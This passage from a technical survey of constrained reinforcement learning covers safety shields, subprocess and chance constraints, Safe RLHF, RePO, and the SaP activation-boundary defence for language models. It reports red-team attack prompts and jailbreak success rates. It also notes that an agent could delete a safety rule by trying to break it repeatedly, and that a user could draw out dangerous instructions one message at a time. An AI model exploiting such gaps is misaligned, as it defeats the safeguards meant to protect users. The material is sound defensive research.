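In one test, an agent had to follow a randomly moving particle as closely as possible but was allowed to collide with it only a limited number of times in 50 steps. After 60,000 training episodes, the agent stayed within the limit in just over the required 85 percent of episodes. A version that adjusted the weight using the measured success rate, without the confidence calculation, was safer than necessary and earned less reward. In a second test, an agent had to cross a small grid past a moving obstacle.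 It easily exceeded the required 90 percent because the quickest route also left less time for collisions.

The limit on collisions depends on past collisions, but the agent's network didn't receive the collision count. The agent therefore couldn't keep a greater distance after reaching the limit. Adding an automaton's state to the agent's state would have made this possible.

Belzner and Wirsing do not promise safety during learning, and they concede that their method can still produce policies that violate the requirement. The guarantee also covers only episodes of fixed length. If a tank policy just met the 85 percent requirement and its episodes were independent, it would have about a 20 percent chance of completing ten in a row without a violation. However, the agent needs no model of the flows, and the designer can set the required probability below 100 percent when certainty would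 sacrifice too much performance.

### Limits on every step

A per-step limit doesn't require temporal logic. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), for example, uses one in place of an average constraint. Algorithms designed for budgets adapt poorly to such limits. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes existing model-free methods as either breaking hard constraints or satisfying them with extremely low task performance, as also happened with the four-legged Doggo in Safety Gym.

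Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, combine a limit on each step with the backward computation. An action is safe if its mean cost is at most $\tau$ and every state it might lead to has a safe action of its own. They measure violations over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\big(0,\;c_h(s_h^k,a_h^k)-\tau\big),$$

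so a cheap step cannot make up for an expensive one. With $\tau=0.25$, two steps with mean costs of 0.5 and 0 have an acceptable average but add 0.25 to the total violation. The limit applies to the mean cost of an action, though. An action that causes an accident with a cost of 1 one time in five has a mean cost of 0.2 and counts as safe, so this is weaker than a hard constraint on what actually happens.

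Their algorithm has to learn the costs and the transition probabilities. It treats an action as safe until the data show otherwise, so it exceeds the limit while learning. They prove that, with high probability, the total violation grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt K$, apart from logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many episodes would allow only about ten times as much violation. If every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the bound grows even more slowly.

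Rare dangers are hard to learn by trial and error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent needs about $1/0.1^2=100$ tries to recognize a dead end whose only action exceeds the limit by 0.1. If an earlier action leads there once in a thousand times, the agent needs about 100,000 tries to recognize that action as unsafe. Someone who already knows about the dead end can put it in a shield's model, so the agent needs none of these tries.

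### Rules written by a language model

Writing the formulas also takes expertise. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses a second language model to write them. The first model (GPT-4.1) chooses actions in a simulated household or in Minecraft. The second (o3-mini) reads the record of a finished run and proposes rules of the form $G(\text{condition}\rightarrow X\,\text{permitted or forbidden action})$, for example that an agent with a wooden pickaxe must not craft another. A checker tests each proposed action against the rules, and if the action breaks one, the first model has to choose again.

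The rules raised the share of 100 household tasks completed from 47 to 72 percent. In Minecraft, the same planner obtained a diamond in four of five runs without the rules, taking 45.5 actions on average. With the rules, it obtained one in all five runs, taking 35.8 actions on average. The share of failed actions fell from 23 to 4.5 percent. Another planner failed to obtain a wooden tool in any of five runs without the rules, but obtained a diamond in every run with them.

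The Minecraft results come from only five runs per version. On the household tasks, the second model wrote its rules after up to two rounds of studying failures on the same tasks, so some of the gain may come from another attempt. These tests don't show whether the rules would help with new tasks. Many household failures occurred because the vocabulary was too limited. Four plates can go into four boxes in 24 ways, and the model struggled to write a formula that allowed them all.

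LogicGuard also has no backward computation. Suppose the second model read the record of an overflow in the small tank. A rule against leaving the valve open at level 9 would fit the record but come too late, because the valve would still have to stay open. The useful rule forbids opening the valve at level 7, and the model would have to infer it from the record, after at least one overflow.

LogicGuard also deletes a rule if the agent runs into it more than a set number of times, so that the agent doesn't get stuck. That makes sense for a rule about surplus pickaxes, which can easily be wrong. If safety rules were deleted this way, an agent could remove one by trying to break it often enough. Gokhale and colleagues provide for fixed safety rules written by experts, but their experiments used only the rules that the second model wrote.

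## Limits that must hold from every point onward: a proposal of 2026

A shield checks every action, but the standard CMDP constraint applies only once, to the average over all runs from the start. Suppose a delivery robot finds its usual route blocked in 1 percent of its runs and then crosses a crowded hall, where it takes 25 unsafe steps, while in all other runs it takes none. Its expected cost is $0.01\times 25=0.25$, which meets a budget of 0.25. Once the robot enters the hall, the expected cost of the rest of the run is 25, a hundred times the budget. The policy is still feasible because the constraint averages this cost with the zero cost of the other 99 percent of runs.

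Discounting creates a second gap. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at step 500 counts about 0.0066 times as much as one at the start. A robot could obey the rule for 500 steps and then break it at every step after that. Its discounted total would be about 0.66 counted from the start, which is within a budget of 1, but 100 counted from step 500.

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose to close both gaps by applying a limit again after every history that can occur. Their examples include a robot that reaches a narrow passage near people and an online service whose operators track an error budget and may freeze new releases when it runs out. In both cases the risk from the current point onward matters, and a good average measured from an earlier point gives little assurance about that risk.

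### Why planning again midway does not help

Solving a CMDP again whenever the situation changes can produce a plan that conflicts with the original, because different situations draw on the same budget. Doing this in an ordinary MDP does no harm, since the best plan from the start is also the best plan from every state it reaches.

The robot from the background section has a fast route that earns 10 at a cost of 1, a slow route that earns 4 at no cost, and a budget of 0.25. If half of its trips are urgent and the fast route earns 20 on those, a unit of cost gains 16 on an urgent trip but only 6 on any other. The best policy therefore takes the fast route on half of the urgent trips and the slow route on all other trips, earning 8 on average.

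If one trip in ten is urgent, the best policy takes the fast route on all the urgent trips and on a sixth of the others. If every trip is urgent, it takes the fast route on a quarter of them. The best behavior depends on how often each situation occurs, as in the background section's two-state example, because Wachi and colleagues define the expected cost as an average over the starting distribution.

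A robot that learns its trip is urgent and solves the problem again with a budget of 0.25 takes the fast route with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5. If it does this on every trip, its average cost is still 0.25, but its average reward falls from 8 to 6.75. On a trip with four legs, giving each leg a fresh budget of 0.25 could raise the expected total cost to 1. Subtracting the actual costs so far from the budget also fails. A robot that takes the fast route on the first leg has already incurred a cost of 1, which exceeds the budget of 0.25, so no policy for the remaining legs would be feasible, even though the original plan allowed such trips.

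El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, describe the same difficulty for limits on the probability of being in a given place at a given time. For example, search-and-rescue vehicles may be allowed to enter a certain region only rarely. These limits make the decisions in different states depend on each other, so an algorithm can't work backward and choose the best action in each state separately. Their method uses only decisions that respect the limits from every permitted starting distribution. The resulting policy doesn't depend on the starting distribution, and it may not be optimal, but it guarantees a minimum reward.

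Planning again does work if the agent carries forward the right budget for each situation. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, has the agent choose these budgets along with its action. With a budget $b$ in state $s$, it may choose action $a$ and budgets $b_{s'}$ for the possible next states as long as

$$c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b.$$

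When half of the trips are urgent, the right budgets are 0.5 for an urgent trip and 0 for any other. Solving again with those budgets reproduces the plan. But the same rule lets the robot with the blocked route assign a budget of 25 to the hall and 0 to everything else.

### A limit after every history

A subprocess-constrained MDP (S-CMDP) adds a threshold $\theta(s)$ for each state. The onward cost after a history $h$ is the expected discounted cost from that point on:

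$$V_c^\pi(h)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,c(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\;\Big|\;h\Big].$$

The agent maximizes its expected reward from the start subject to

$$V_c^\pi(h)\le\theta(s_t)\quad\text{for every history } h=(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t) \text{ that can occur under } \pi.$$

Discounting restarts at each history, so a violation at step 500 counts in full once the robot reaches step 500. A rare history has to meet its threshold just as a common one does. With a threshold of 0.25 in the hall, the robot would have to find a safer way across or stay out.

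The limit still applies to an average over possible futures, and past costs don't lower the limit on future costs. A robot can therefore commit several violations in one run, but the probability falls quickly as the number of violations grows. Suppose a violation costs 1, any other step costs 0, there is no discounting, and the threshold is 0.25 everywhere. After any history, the chance of at least one more violation is at most 0.25, so the chance of 25 or more in a run is at most $0.25^{25}$, less than one in a thousand trillion. With the same threshold, the standard constraint allows 25 or more violations with a probability of 1 percent.

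The thresholds need care, however, because if no policy can meet the threshold in some state, the agent must avoid every action that could lead there, however small the probability. If every route has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a hall that the robot can't cross within an expected cost of 0.25, no policy is feasible, and the designer has to raise the threshold for the hall. In a large problem, the designer would have to set thousands of thresholds or find a sensible formula for them.

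### An example that requires memory

Under the standard constraint, a policy doesn't need memory, but Gan and Mandal use a three-state example to show that an S-CMDP can require it. A run begins in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, moves to $s_3$ whatever the agent does, and then ends. The agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$. Choosing $b$ in $s_3$ earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, and all other rewards and costs are zero. The threshold is 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in the other two states.

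Suppose a policy depends only on the current state and chooses $b$ in $s_3$ with probability $q$. The onward cost from $s_1$ is $\gamma q$. This must be 0, so $q=0$ and the policy's return is 0. A policy that also depends on the starting state can choose $a$ after $s_1$ and $b$ after $s_2$. It meets every threshold and has a return of $\gamma/2$, or 0.495 with $\gamma=0.99$. Letting the policy depend on the time step instead doesn't help, because the agent reaches $s_3$ at the same step in every run.

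A policy that chooses $b$ half the time regardless of the start would have the same expected reward and cost, so memory has no advantage here in a standard CMDP. But after $s_1$, that policy's onward cost is $\gamma/2$, which exceeds the threshold of 0 there.

The threshold in $s_3$ alone would permit $b$ in every run, but the agent has to avoid $b$ after $s_1$ because of a limit that applied one step earlier. An agent that solved the S-CMDP again in $s_3$ without regard to its history would always choose $b$ and break that limit. So even subprocess constraints don't make it safe to replan from scratch.

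### Why memory makes the problem easier

A designer might accept a lower reward to get a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state. Gan and Mandal prove that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, even if the answer only has to come within a small fixed distance of the optimum and may exceed each threshold by a small fixed amount.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into an S-CMDP. The puzzle is to assign true or false to variables so that every clause, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_4$", holds. In the S-CMDP, a clause is chosen at random and the agent picks one of its three terms. The agent then moves to a state for that term's variable and chooses between two actions, which stand for true and false. It earns the full reward only if this action agrees with the term it picked.

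A stationary policy must act the same way in a variable's state whichever clause led there. Its actions therefore define one assignment of truth values, and it can earn the full reward on every clause only if that assignment satisfies them all. An agent with memory can treat $x_1$ as true after one clause and false after another, so it can earn the full reward without finding such an assignment.

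The number of possible histories that a policy with memory must handle can grow exponentially with their length, so Gan and Mandal avoid listing them. Their algorithm, value-set iteration, computes in polynomial time the action probabilities for any given history when the agent needs them.

### Value sets and targets

Ordinary dynamic programming stores one number for each state, the highest reward available from there. Value-set iteration stores a set of pairs for each state. Each pair contains an expected reward and an expected cost that the same feasible policy achieves. In the three-state example, the set for $s_3$ contains every pair $(q,q)$ with $q$ between 0 and 1. The set for $s_2$ contains the pairs $(\gamma q,\gamma q)$. For $s_1$, the threshold removes every pair except $(0,0)$.

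A pair $v$ belongs to the value set $\mathcal V(s)$ if its cost is at most $\theta(s)$ and the agent can build it from a choice of action, possibly random, followed by pairs from the next states' sets:

$$v=\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\big(r(s,a),c(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,w(a,s')\Big],\qquad w(a,s')\in\mathcal V(s').$$

The same equation produces the policy. The agent's first target is the pair with the highest reward in the set for its starting state. The agent solves the equation for the action probabilities and the next targets $w$. It then takes an action $a$, observes the new state $s'$ and uses $w(a,s')$ as its new target.

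From $s_2$, the target $(\gamma,\gamma)$ becomes $(1,1)$ in $s_3$, which the agent can meet only by choosing $b$. From $s_1$, the target $(0,0)$ stays the same in $s_3$, so the agent chooses $a$. The agent doesn't have to store its history, because the current target contains all it needs to know about the past.

To find the sets, the algorithm starts with all pairs within the largest possible range of rewards and costs. It then repeatedly removes the pairs that the agent can't build from those that remain, much as the water tank's shield deleted unsafe states. It starts with large sets because the equation also holds if every set is empty, so an algorithm that began with empty sets would stop there.

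The exact sets can keep gaining corners, so the algorithm rounds them to a grid. With a grid spacing of $(1-\gamma)\min(\epsilon,\delta/2)$, the resulting policy earns a reward within $\epsilon$ of the best feasible reward and exceeds each threshold by at most $\delta$. In each round, the algorithm uses a linear program to determine whether each grid point stays, and it stops when a round removes no points.

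For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the problem size, $1/\epsilon$, and $1/\delta$, but it can still be very long. If rewards and costs range from −1 to 1, with $\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the grid has about 4 million points per state. With $\gamma=0.99$ it has about 40 billion, because it must be ten times finer and ten times wider in both dimensions.

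Gan and Mandal's software searches for the corners of each set instead of checking every point. They report results for one problem with 4 states and 5 actions, where the sets stopped changing after 37 rounds. The method works on this small example, but that is little evidence about problems of practical size, and they don't compare it with other methods. The algorithm also requires known transition probabilities and handles only one cost. A second cost would add a third dimension to the grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of costs. Gan and Mandal name multiple costs and learning without a model as next steps.

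### Limits on what a run has already cost

A subprocess constraint limits future cost. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the accumulated cost at every moment of every run:

$$\Pr_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{t}c_h\le B\ \text{ for all } t\Big]=1.$$

The proposal's example is a vehicle driving between two cities. The fuel used on each road is a cost, the tank's capacity is the budget, and refueling is a negative cost. A limit only on the final total would be too weak, because a route could satisfy it even if the vehicle ran out of fuel before reaching a filling station, since refueling there would bring the total back within the budget.

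To meet an anytime constraint without being far too cautious, the agent has to know the running total of its costs. Suppose a run has two steps and a budget of 1. The first step costs 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent can do nothing or take an action that earns 100 and costs 1. If it knows the first cost, it can take the action whenever that cost is 0, and it earns 50 on average. If it doesn't know the first cost, it must never take the action, and it earns nothing. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large even with one state, two actions and two steps.

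In the same example, lowering the budget from 1 to 0.99 rules out the rewarding action, so the best reward falls from 50 to 0. Under an expected-cost constraint, the same change would lower the best reward only from 75 to 74. A small error in measuring a cost can therefore matter much more under an anytime constraint.

McMahan and Zhu therefore use state augmentation, adding the running total to the state, so the best policy doesn't need to randomize. The number of possible totals determines how hard the problem is to solve. If each of 100 steps costs a whole number from 0 to 10, there are at most 1,001 totals, but with costs to six decimal places there could be about a billion. In general the problem is NP-hard, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. With two budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard.

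*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses the remaining budget as the extra state variable, with costs that are never negative. On every step after the budget runs out, a large penalty replaces the ordinary score. Because the method changes the environment and not the learning algorithm, it can be combined with many existing algorithms. A policy trained with one budget can also work with others.

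The penalty is infinite in theory, but in practice the designer chooses a finite number, so the guarantee is only approximate. If an action gains 1 and exceeds the budget once in 10,000 tries, the penalties that follow must total more than 10,000 to deter the agent. Still, this penalty is easier to set than a fixed penalty per unit of cost, because the designer can set it higher than necessary without affecting runs that stay within the budget.

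Sootla and colleagues discount the costs, which brings back the second gap. With a budget of 0.25 and $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that has committed no violations for 500 steps can then commit 47 in a row without exceeding the budget. If costs are undiscounted and never negative, a limit on the total in every run is stricter than a subprocess constraint with the same threshold. A limit on the total suits a fuel tank, because fuel already used is no longer available, but it is less suited to protecting people in a hall, who need the same protection whether or not the robot took risks earlier in the day.

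### Limits on probability and on the worst runs

Between averages and certainty, a designer can limit the probability of a high total. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study this kind of limit, known as a chance constraint:

$$\Pr_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

A chance constraint limits how often runs go over budget but not by how much. If $\delta$ is 1 percent, the robot with the blocked route is feasible whether the hall costs 25 or 2,500. Once a run has gone over budget, the agent also has no reason to limit further costs in that run.

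Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the excess into account. It is the average cost of the worst runs, for example the worst 5 percent. Sootla and colleagues give the formula, in which $X$ is the total cost of a run and $\alpha$ is 0.95 for the worst 5 percent:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_\nu\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,X-\nu)\big]\Big).$$

For the robot with the blocked route, the worst 5 percent of runs consist of 1 percent that cost 25 and 4 percent that cost nothing, so the CVaR is 5. Without discounting, the various measures give very different pictures of the same policy:

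| Measure | Robot with the blocked route |
|---|---|
| Expected total from the start | 0.25 |
| Probability of any unsafe step | 1 percent |
| CVaR of the worst 5 percent of runs | 5 |
| Highest total in any run | 25 |
| Highest onward cost after any history | 25 |

The first three are all calculated from the start, so none of them separately limits the risk for a robot already in the hall.

Chance constraints are considered hard to learn because the probability of violating them depends on the whole run. Lu and Yi track the remaining budget, rounding the initial budget down and each cost up so that rounding can only underestimate what is left. They build a table of violation probabilities for each state, remaining budget and time, and use the same set of samples to check every candidate policy.

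They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{|S||A|}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\rho^2}\right),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward. The loss is measured against the best policy whose violation probability, after rounding, is below the limit by a margin of $\rho$. The part that depends on $\varepsilon$ is the same as for learning an ordinary MDP, so a chance constraint need not require much more data. But the result assumes that each action has only a few possible next states. It also assumes a solver that can find a nearly optimal policy once the samples are in, and Lu and Yi make no claim that such a solver would be fast.

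### How much approximation is necessary

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) addresses that computing problem for most of these limits together. Its lay summary describes a self-driving vehicle with an anytime limit on fuel, an expected limit on carbon dioxide and a chance constraint on wear. An earlier algorithm, in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024), could handle only one limit at a time and no chance constraints.

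The new algorithm splits each budget among the possible next states. Finding the best split is a knapsack problem, so the algorithm rounds the budgets and processes the next states one at a time. The resulting policy achieves at least as much reward as the best feasible policy but may exceed each limit by up to $\epsilon$. For a chance constraint, it may exceed both the budget and the permitted probability by up to $\epsilon$.

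Some relaxation of this kind is unavoidable unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The background section explained why this is so for deterministic policies with two limits. For every type of limit except the expected total, the problem remains hard even when policies may randomize.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time only when the number of limits is fixed. With $m$ limits, $H$ steps and $S$ states, its time bound includes the factor $H^{6m+1}S^{4m+2}/\epsilon^{3m}$. For 10 states and 10 steps, adding a second limit multiplies the bound by ten billion, and by a further $1/\epsilon^3$. McMahan also proves that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth entirely, because finding a policy that approximately meets all the limits is NP-hard when their number grows with the size of the problem, even as a small power of it.

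This result doesn't apply to every long list of rules. New York's 300 tax rules caused no such difficulty because each one only removed actions from the list for a single case. An S-CMDP has a separate limit for every history, but all the limits are on the same cost, so one pair of numbers is enough to track them.

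## A language model trained under a limit on harm

A program can count miles of bad road, staff hours and unsafe steps, but nobody has a formula for how harmful a paragraph of text is. So in *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) fitted a cost function to people's judgments of how harmful a chatbot's answers were. They then trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping this learned cost within a limit.

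The method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. In RLHF, annotators choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. A single score has to cover everything annotators care about, even when those things conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed plan is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so each annotator has to decide alone how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

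### Two judgments of each answer

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. The model generated three to six answers to each training prompt. A team of 70 crowdworkers first labeled each answer as safe or unsafe. A safe answer had to pose no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, including hate speech and animal abuse. The crowdworkers then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

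The annotators agreed on 69 percent of the helpfulness judgments and 67 percent of the safety judgments, compared with 62 percent when they had to give one overall preference. The improvement is modest, but the separate labels also helped in training. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a related project with a larger dataset, also found that models trained on separate labels clearly outperformed models trained on a single preference.

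The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$. The probability that a person finds one answer more helpful than another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A difference of 2, for example, means a probability of 88 percent. The cost model gives a second score, $C(x,y)$, which has to fit both the comparisons and the safety labels:

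$$\Pr(y\text{ is more harmful than }y')=\sigma\big(C(x,y)-C(x,y')\big),\qquad \Pr(y\text{ is harmful})=\sigma\big(C(x,y)\big).$$

Comparisons determine only the differences between costs. Adding 100 to every cost would fit them equally well, so comparisons alone are not enough to set a limit. The labels fix zero as the cost at which an answer is as likely to be harmful as safe.

In the first round of training, the cost model classified 96 percent of test answers correctly but picked the more harmful answer in only 74 percent of pairs. In the next two rounds its classification accuracy was about 85 percent.

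### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of 0 or less. That is a hard constraint, and they judged it too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le -d.$$

The average covers all training prompts and all the answers the model $\pi$ might give. A Lagrange multiplier sets how heavily harm is penalized, and training adjusts this multiplier much as it did for the simulated robots. Another penalty keeps the model's text close to what the starting model would write.

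The conference version, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), gives the number of answer pairs in each round, and these numbers add up to 95,158.

| Round | Prompts | Pairs of answers | Both safe | Both harmful | Limit on average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,318 | 31,335 | 41% | 44% | 0 |
| 2 | 4,893 | 30,523 | 62% | 21% | −3 |
| 3 | 5,550 | 33,300 | 83% | 6% | −3 |

Each round used answers from the latest model, new labels, and new reward and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers attacked the model with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and added the successful ones to the training prompts.

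Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent after the third round. Human judges also rated the final model 364 points higher for helpfulness, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 89 percent of comparisons. However, Dai and colleagues put together the evaluation prompts themselves. Many targeted the same 14 categories, and others came from the researchers' own attacks. The 2.45 percent therefore measures the kinds of harm that the training was designed to reduce.

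Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the best of the others, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. This doesn't show that the adjustable multiplier reaches a better policy, because the researchers tried no weights between 2 and 5 and may have missed the right one. In theory, the right fixed weight should do just as well here, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model means each weight has only one best policy.

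### Nearly a single decision

In this CMDP, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The text can be up to 512 tokens long, but the cost model scores the answer only once, when it is complete, so every token before the last has a cost of zero. The transitions are deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

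The whole answer can therefore count as one action. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) defines the problem this way, with a policy that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over complete responses. Choosing a response resembles the delivery robot's choice of route, but with vastly more options. The model still has to learn which early words lead to harmful endings, but no outside events affect the text that follows them.

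Dai and colleagues trained on single exchanges, so the constraint did not cover a horizon of several turns. They left longer conversations to future work. If a user asks for dangerous instructions one step per message, each answer might have an acceptable cost, but nothing would limit the total. This gap matters more for language models that use tools over many turns.

### What the average permits

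In Safety Gym, a safe step has a cost of 0, so it uses none of the budget but cannot offset the cost of an unsafe step. A language model's safe answers have negative learned costs, so they can offset the costs of harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, two answers have costs of −10 and 5. Their average of −2.5 meets a limit of 0, although the second answer is harmful. If every safe answer cost −10 and every harmful one cost 5, a limit of 0 would allow two thirds of all answers to be harmful. A stricter limit of −3 would still allow 47 percent.

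The credit is also out of proportion to the gain in safety. At a cost of −10, an answer has an estimated 1 in 22,000 chance of being harmful. Lowering the cost to −20 makes almost no practical difference, but it offsets two answers with costs of 5, each with an estimated 99 percent chance of being harmful. If the cost were 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, a limit on the average cost would limit the share of harmful answers.

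### A limit for each answer

Peng and colleagues return to the hard constraint that Dai and colleagues gave up. Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces the cost $C$ with $\max(0,C)$, so that a safe answer counts as 0 however safe it is. Training then aims to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C(x,y))\big],$$

along with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In each batch, safe answers affect only the model's helpfulness, while harmful answers also push it to reduce their cost. The weight $\lambda$ rises as long as there are harmful answers and never falls, up to a cap of 15 in the Alpaca experiment.

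This $\lambda$ is not a Lagrange multiplier in the earlier sense, and the usual guarantee of strong duality does not apply, because an average of nonnegative numbers cannot be strictly below a limit of 0. With a finite weight, the reward for some harmful answers can still exceed their penalty. A language model that gives every token a nonzero probability also can never rule out a harmful answer completely. RePO therefore pushes the model toward meeting the hard constraint but does not guarantee that it will.

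Peng and colleagues tested for safety compensation by choosing training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit still left about a third of the answers in each batch unsafe, whereas RePO left only a few. They also compared finished models, including one trained with SACPO, which learns directly from preference data without reinforcement learning.

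| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF, round 1 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
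| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca was more than 12 points below its cost limit of 0, yet the same cost model classified more than 9 percent of its answers as harmful. RePO reduced that share to about 4 percent and raised the average helpfulness score by 1.01, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71.

The cost model's scores are weak evidence here because the same model supplied the training signal. GPT-4o's ratings are more independent, and they gave RePO a larger lead. The GPT-4o percentages are lower partly because most of the prompts came from four outside collections. The comparison on Alpaca is also somewhat unfair to Safe RLHF, because Peng and colleagues used its first-round model, which was trained before the attack prompts and the stricter limit were introduced. They also trained Llama3.2-3B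 with both methods themselves, and RePO led there too, although the two runs had different learning rates.

### Boundaries inside the model

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, leave the language model's weights unchanged and correct its internal state as it generates text. They formulate generation as a CMDP in which the action is the next token and each of several unknown costs has its own budget. Research on learning constraints from demonstrations (see the next section) suggested that such constraints might be linear in suitable features of the text.

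A language model turns text into lists of numbers as it processes it. Llama2-7B, for example, has 4,096 numbers per token at its 20th layer. Chen and colleagues add a small network that converts these numbers into 16,384 features, $f$, and they define the safe region by $K$ linear boundaries:

$$\phi_k\cdot f\le\xi_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K.$$

The region inside all the boundaries is called a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces. The method, named SaP for "safety polytope", learns the directions $\phi_k$ and the limits $\xi_k$ from examples labeled safe or unsafe. A safe example should be inside every boundary, while an unsafe one has to be outside only one of them. The main part of the training loss is

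$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;\kappa+\phi_k\cdot f-\xi_k\big)+\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\max\big(0,\;\kappa-\phi_z\cdot f+\xi_z\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is a safety margin and $z$ is the boundary assigned to an unsafe example. This is usually the boundary that the example exceeds most, but the algorithm reassigns some examples so that a few boundaries do not end up with all of them. Suppose $\kappa=1$ and an example is 3 units inside one boundary and 2 units outside another. If its label is "unsafe", it adds nothing to the loss. If its label is "safe", it adds 3, and training moves the second boundary outward or the example inward.

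The experiments on attacks count every token of a harmful answer as unsafe, even those in a harmless opening. This gives the learner a crude signal that the opening led to harm. The water tank's shield similarly excluded water levels that would lead to an overflow, but it calculated those levels from a model of the flows.

When the language model writes, a program checks the boundaries before each token. If the internal state is outside, the program looks for the smallest change that would bring it back inside:

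$$\min_h\;\lVert h-h_0\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi_k\cdot f(h)\le\xi_k\ \text{ for every } k.$$

Here $h_0$ is the original list of numbers at that layer, and $h$ is the edited list, from which the model computes the next token. In practice, the program takes 100 gradient steps to reduce a weighted sum of the change and the violations. This replaces the constraint with a penalty whose weight is set by hand, at 0.25 for one model and 10 for another, so the edited state may still be outside the learned region.

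Chen and colleagues tested three models against nine kinds of attack, which are prompts or methods designed to make a model give harmful answers. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, to check whether the models kept their abilities.

| Model | Successful attacks, before and after | MMLU accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% → 0.26% | 45.8% → 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% → 3.25% | 63.4% → 63.3% |
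| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% → 11.81% | 52.7% → 52.7% |

Nearly all the remaining successes against Qwen2 came from one attack, which worked every time with or without the boundaries. The other eight attacks succeeded 0.8 percent of the time on average. The training examples came only from the three most effective of those eight.

An ordinary neural network classified 97 percent of the Llama2 test examples correctly, compared with 91 percent for the polytope, but it did not give a better defense. When Chen and colleagues used the network to correct the model's internal state, about 5 percent of attacks still succeeded.

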